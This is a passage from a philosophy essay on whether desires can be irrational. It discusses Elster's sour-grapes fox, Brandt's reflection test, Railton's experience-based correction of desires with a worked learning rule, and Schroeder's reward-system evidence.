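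If the fox believes that the grapes are sour, Hume could blame that belief. But the preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* describes a fox who has no opinion about their taste and stops wanting them. This fox makes no mistake about the grapes and has no unsatisfied desire for them, so if anything is wrong with his attitude, it must be the way he acquired it.

### Three ways for preferences to change

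Elster distinguished the fox's change of preference from two others. In character planning, a person knows her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. For example, a runner with a ruined knee might try to become fond of swimming. In learning, experience changes a person's preferences, as when someone eats grapes and finds she doesn't like them.

Learning seems unobjectionable because the change in desire depends on what grapes are like. If someone brought a ladder, the person who had tasted them would still not want any. The fox probably would want them again, since he stopped only because they were out of reach. Like the fox's change, the runner's depends on what she can do, but she made it for a purpose and could explain it.

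Expected utility theory doesn't count any of them as irrational. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that Elster had a thin and a broad theory of rationality. The thin theory takes a person's preferences and feasible options as given, and the broad theory also examines whether her beliefs and preferences are rational. According to Colburn, Elster thought that rational beliefs must rest on the available evidence and rational desires must be autonomous. But Elster found no satisfactory definition of autonomy and treated it as a "mere residual", whatever is left after we remove the desires that certain irrational processes have shaped. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why those processes are bad.

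Elster's explanations of how the fox differs from the runner have problems too. He called the fox's change "purely causal", but the runner's decision to take up swimming presumably has causes as well. He also said that the fox's change happens without the fox's knowledge. But people rarely choose to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks this makes a desire for food or sleep suspect.

Elster's remaining suggestion was that drives shape the fox's preferences, while preferences about preferences shape the runner's. Colburn replies with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband wants to have only obedient desires, so she unknowingly suppresses her desire not to wash the dishes. A preference about her preferences has shaped what she wants, yet the result does not seem autonomous.

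Colburn's own answer is that the fox is under covert influence, meaning that he is necessarily unaware of what explains his preference. A hungry person can learn why she is hungry and still want lunch, but the fox presumably couldn't go on looking down on the grapes if he recognized that he does so because he can't reach them. This explains why his case resembles self-deception, but it shows that he didn't decide for himself what to want, which is a different fault from wanting something irrational. If the grapes had really been sour, the same covert process would have left him with a sensible preference.

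### When it makes sense to want what one can have

A desire that can't be satisfied is frustrating and may take up time and effort better spent elsewhere. The preface to *Sour Grapes* says that Stoics and Buddhists who want their desires to fit the world seem perfectly rational when they change those desires. A Humean can agree, since dropping a hopeless desire may help a person satisfy many of her other desires. For example, most people have told themselves to get over someone, and it was usually good advice.

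But this defence doesn't show that the runner judges running any better than the fox judges grapes. Her bad knee makes the desire to run inconvenient, just as a demon's threat can make a desire for mud convenient, but neither fact bears on whether running or mud is worth wanting. She does better than the fox because she keeps her opinion of running while she learns to like swimming. Elster noticed this difference, observing that character planning tends to upgrade the options a person has, whereas the fox's kind of change usually downgrades the ones she lacks and often goes further than it needs to.

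Unplanned adaptation can be sensible as well. Suppose Irene loses her hearing in middle age. Without deciding to, she stops wanting to go to concerts and becomes a passionate gardener. Years later, she realises that her deafness explains the change, and she is glad she changed. She does not seem to have done anything wrong. Her case suggests that whether a person can accept a preference once she knows where it came from matters more than whether she noticed the change at the time.

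That test has a limit, because people who have always had very little may approve of wanting very little. A woman who grew up where girls couldn't go to school may sincerely say that she never wanted to go and is content. Elster's interest in the fox came partly from cases like this. If justice consisted in satisfying people's wants, the fox would lose nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. That is a strong objection to measuring how well a society treats people by how satisfied they are. But it doesn't show that the woman is irrational, and most of us would criticize whoever kept her out of school, not her.

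### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt wanted to criticize desires using only facts and logic. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed the test that Hubin attacked: a desire is irrational if it would not survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts, and rational otherwise. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, adds that the reflection must come at an appropriate time and that nobody may influence the person with prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or relaxation techniques, because these could introduce someone else's values.

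Brandt based the test on a theory about where desires come from. In a paper in Fehige and Wessels's *Preferences* (1998), he argued that people come to want a type of event more when it has accompanied pleasant events in the past. Such associations can go wrong when a person generalizes from abnormal cases, misses important differences between cases, overlooks unpleasant facts, or adopts a preference that a teacher suggested. A temporary mood can also distort what she wants. Brandt thought we could rationally criticize a preference if reflecting on such a defect would change it.

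Suppose Martin's family often went hungry when he was a boy. Full cupboards meant a good week, and he came to love the sight of them. He is now well off and lives opposite a supermarket, but he fills room after room with tins of food. We can apply Brandt's test to his desire to stockpile food.

1. Check that the desire is intrinsic. Martin still wants the tins when he puts any thought of eating them, or of a shortage, out of his mind.
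2. Collect the relevant facts. He can buy food whenever he likes, he threw away 200 expired tins last year, and full cupboards pleased him as a child because the alternative was hunger.
3. Have him picture these facts vividly and often, particularly when he is about to buy another tin.
4. See whether he still wants the tins.

Martin's desire is irrational if going through the procedure would make it fade, even if he never goes through it.

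Suppose Martin has a brother with the same childhood, the same tins and the same knowledge, but whose desire would survive any amount of reflection. Brandt's test implies that the brother's desire is rational. Brandt accepted this, writing that some desires may resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that these "qualify as rational". The more deeply a bad childhood has affected someone, the more likely his desires are to pass the test.

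Sennett adds the examples of a man who eats compulsively although he knows the dangers, and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. If the facts have no effect on their desires, Brandt has to call those desires rational. He could insist that these people have never fully appreciated the facts, but Sennett thinks that would be speculation or would beg the question. Sennett also suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that information neither removes nor strengthens. This is less absurd than calling the alcoholic's craving rational, but Brandt still couldn't criticize the craving.

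The test can also count harmless desires as irrational, like the squeamish man's taste for tripe in Hubin's example. In a case from *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a 20-year-old knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but 60 is too far away to worry her. Vivid facts might extinguish her strong desire to start smoking. Those facts give her a good reason not to smoke, whereas the squeamish man is merely put off tripe. Brandt's test treats the two desires alike, since true information would remove both.

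The same chapter says that Brandt conflates conditioning with rational deliberation, and that he offers a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. Given the verdict on Martin's brother, even that description may be too generous. But the point about conditioning is right, and it also applies to beliefs. Hearing about plane crashes every day can make someone believe that flying is dangerous without giving her good evidence for it.

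### Railton and the disappointing fruit

In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire*, Peter Railton argues that experience can correct desires much as it corrects beliefs. On his account, to desire something is to have a favourable feeling towards the idea of it. That feeling gives rise to an expectation that the thing will be satisfying or beneficial, and to a matching degree of motivation to get it. The feeling tends to weaken if the experience is worse than expected and to grow if it is better.

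Belief works similarly. A person's confidence that her watch is accurate makes her expect to arrive on time, and arriving late reduces that confidence. Railton points out that a degree of confidence, like a desire, is not true or false. People can still learn by revising how confident they are, so the fact that desires aren't true or false doesn't show that people can't learn by revising what they want.

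Suppose a woman at a market sees a fruit she has never tried and craves it. A simple rule shows how experience could regulate the craving:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (experienced reward − old strength).

The learning rate determines how much one experience changes her craving. Suppose her craving has strength 8, the reward from eating the fruit is only 2, and the learning rate is 0.5. Her craving falls to 8 + 0.5 × (2 − 8) = 5. If she eats another that is just as dull, it falls to 5 + 0.5 × (2 − 5) = 3.5. Each fruit halves the gap between her craving and the reward, so her craving approaches 2. Unlike the formal models of preference change that take a person's motivating reasons as given, this rule makes her desire depend on the reward she gets.

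Someone could object that the woman has only corrected a prediction. She wanted a pleasant taste all along and learned that the fruit wouldn't provide one. Railton considers this objection with the example of a lawyer who becomes a partner in her firm after years of work and finds that it isn't the life she wants. A Humean will say that she wanted a satisfying life and had a false belief about what partnership would be like.

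Richard Chappell argues the point further in *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), where he discusses the fruit example from an earlier paper by Railton. He distinguishes five kinds of desire that the woman might have.

| Kind of desire | What she wants | If the fruit tastes bad |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | A new and pleasant taste, from this fruit or anything else | She hasn't got what she wanted |
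| Pure ultimate | The fruit for its own sake, with no further expectation | She has what she wanted |
| Conjunctive | To eat this fruit and for it to taste good | Her desire is thwarted |
| Conditional | To eat this fruit, on condition that it tastes good | Her desire is cancelled |
| Contingent | The fruit for its own sake, though disappointment would make her stop wanting it | She has what she wanted, but loses the desire |

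If her desire is instrumental, conjunctive or conditional, the pleasant taste is part of what she wants, and the bad fruit corrects only her belief about where to find it. If her desire is purely ultimate, it involves no expectation that the bad fruit could prove wrong. Chappell's best guess is that Railton's account applies to contingent intrinsic desires. But these raise the same problem as Brandt's test. Chappell imagines getting a headache whenever he eats ice cream, and developing an aversion to it that remains after he has learned how to avoid the headaches. Experience has changed what he wants for its own sake without showing him that ice cream is bad.

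Railton can fairly reply that something besides the forecast is changing. After one bite, the woman might be certain that all these fruits taste the same. Her forecast would then drop straight to 2 while her craving was still at 5, just as a desire can outlive the belief that supported it. Railton also cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes liking a thing from wanting it. Some addicts still intensely crave a drug that no longer gives them any euphoria. They know what the drug will be like, so their forecast isn't wrong.

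This shows that desires adjust to experience in their own way, but not that the adjustment always improves them. Suppose someone has a desire of strength 1 for heroin and gets a reward of 10 from it. By the same rule, her desire rises to 5.5 after one dose and 7.75 after two. Her desire is getting closer to the reward, but few people would say that she is learning how much heroin deserves to be wanted. Railton asks for more than responsiveness to experience. He says that acquiring a new desire can count as learning when the change responds to relevant evidence and the new valuation corresponds to a genuine value. That answers the heroin example, but it assumes that some things are worth wanting, which the appeal to experience seemed to let us avoid.

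### Evidence from the reward system

The brain contains a system that works somewhat like the rule for the fruit. In another chapter of the same collection, Timothy Schroeder explains that this reward system calculates the difference between actual and expected reward. When a reward is greater than expected, the system releases a burst of dopamine. When the reward is as expected, the dopamine signal stays level, and when it is smaller, the signal dips. The signal helps to select what a person does next and slowly shapes her habits.

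The expectations involved seem to be separate from conscious ones. In an experiment Schroeder describes, people learned by trial and error which visual patterns predicted rain or sunshine. People with amnesia improved almost as quickly as healthy volunteers, although they couldn't consciously recall the earlier trials. People with Parkinson's disease, which reduces the brain's supply of dopamine, remembered the trials normally but performed little better than chance. This supports Railton's claim that experience can change people's dispositions without first changing what they consciously believe. But the task was to predict the weather, so the experiment doesn't show that the same process corrects intrinsic desires.

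Schroeder thinks the evidence favours a Humean view of motivation over the view that people act on judgements about their reasons. As Parkinson's disease gets worse, people find it harder to start an action or switch to a new one, but they don't change their minds about what they have reason to do. If the reward system produced those judgements, damage to it should affect them. Someone who identifies desires with beliefs about reasons could answer that the disease leaves the desires intact and only stops people from acting on them. That answer is harder to give to Schroeder's other evidence, which is that the taste of a mango or the colours of a painting can set off the reward system directly, without a judgement about reasons.

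According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On his view, a person intrinsically desires something because of the same connections that make it count as a reward for her. The reward might be a sweet taste, not telling lies, or a hockey team's victory.

If Schroeder is right, the error signal can't correct an intrinsic desire the way it corrects an expectation. The signal reflects the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward she expected, and her intrinsic desires already determine what counts as a reward. When the fruit disappoints, she learns to expect less from it, but the signal gives her no reason to think she was wrong to want sweet things. The brain's dispositions to treat things as rewards can change over time, but such a change doesn't necessarily correct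 a mistake.

If rewards were just pleasures, we could say that a desire is too strong when its object gives little pleasure. Carolyn Morillo identifies the activity of the reward system with pleasure, while Schroeder thinks this activity is only one of pleasure's normal causes. The evidence seems to favour Schroeder, since some drugs cause pleasure without acting on the reward system, and rats that have lost their reward system still seem to enjoy the taste of food. Even if Morillo is right, it doesn't follow that people should want things only as much as they enjoy them. Someone who wants to know the truth about her father's death may reasonably go on wanting it even as each discovery makes her more miserable.

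### Whether a bad history is a fault in the desire

Suppose Paul is waiting for the results of a medical test. He believes they will be clear because he can't face any other possibility, and they turn out to be clear. His belief is true, but he isn't justified in holding it. Railton makes a similar point about a man who correctly guesses that his basement is leaking. The man's belief fits the facts, but whether it is warranted may depend on how he formed it.

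If Paul then reads the laboratory report and believes it, his belief becomes justified, even though he first formed it by wishful thinking. So the belief was irrational at first because he had nothing better than his wish to support it, not merely because of how he formed it.

The comparison helps a critic of the fox only if desires, like beliefs, need support. A Humean thinks that intrinsic desires don't, so the fox doesn't need the kind of support that the report gives Paul. But someone who thinks that things can be worth wanting has a good reason to distrust the fox's indifference, because the height of a vine is no guide to whether its grapes are good, just as Paul's fear is no guide to his results. This distrust is only a reason to check what the grapes are like, since the indifference may not be mistaken if they are sour.

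A Humean can treat a desire's bad history as a warning too. It may be a sign of a false belief, as in the original fable, or of other desires that the person is neglecting. The fox still likes sweet things, and he might have looked for a fallen branch to climb if he hadn't lost interest so quickly. Martin's tins may be taking up the room where he had hoped to put a piano. In these cases the fault lies in what the person now believes or in how his desires now fit together, and we could describe it without mentioning the past.

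This also explains why judging desires by their history doesn't help much with the woman who prefers ruin to a scratch on her finger. She can have either outcome, so she hasn't talked herself out of wanting something beyond her reach. We can also suppose that her preference would survive any amount of vivid reflection, and that her unscratched finger would please her as much as she expected. Her preference would then pass all of these tests and still seem just as strange. Now suppose that a hypnotist had secretly given another woman the ordinary preference for a scratch over losing her home and her friends. She might be furious when she found out, but she would have no reason to start preferring ruin to the scratch.
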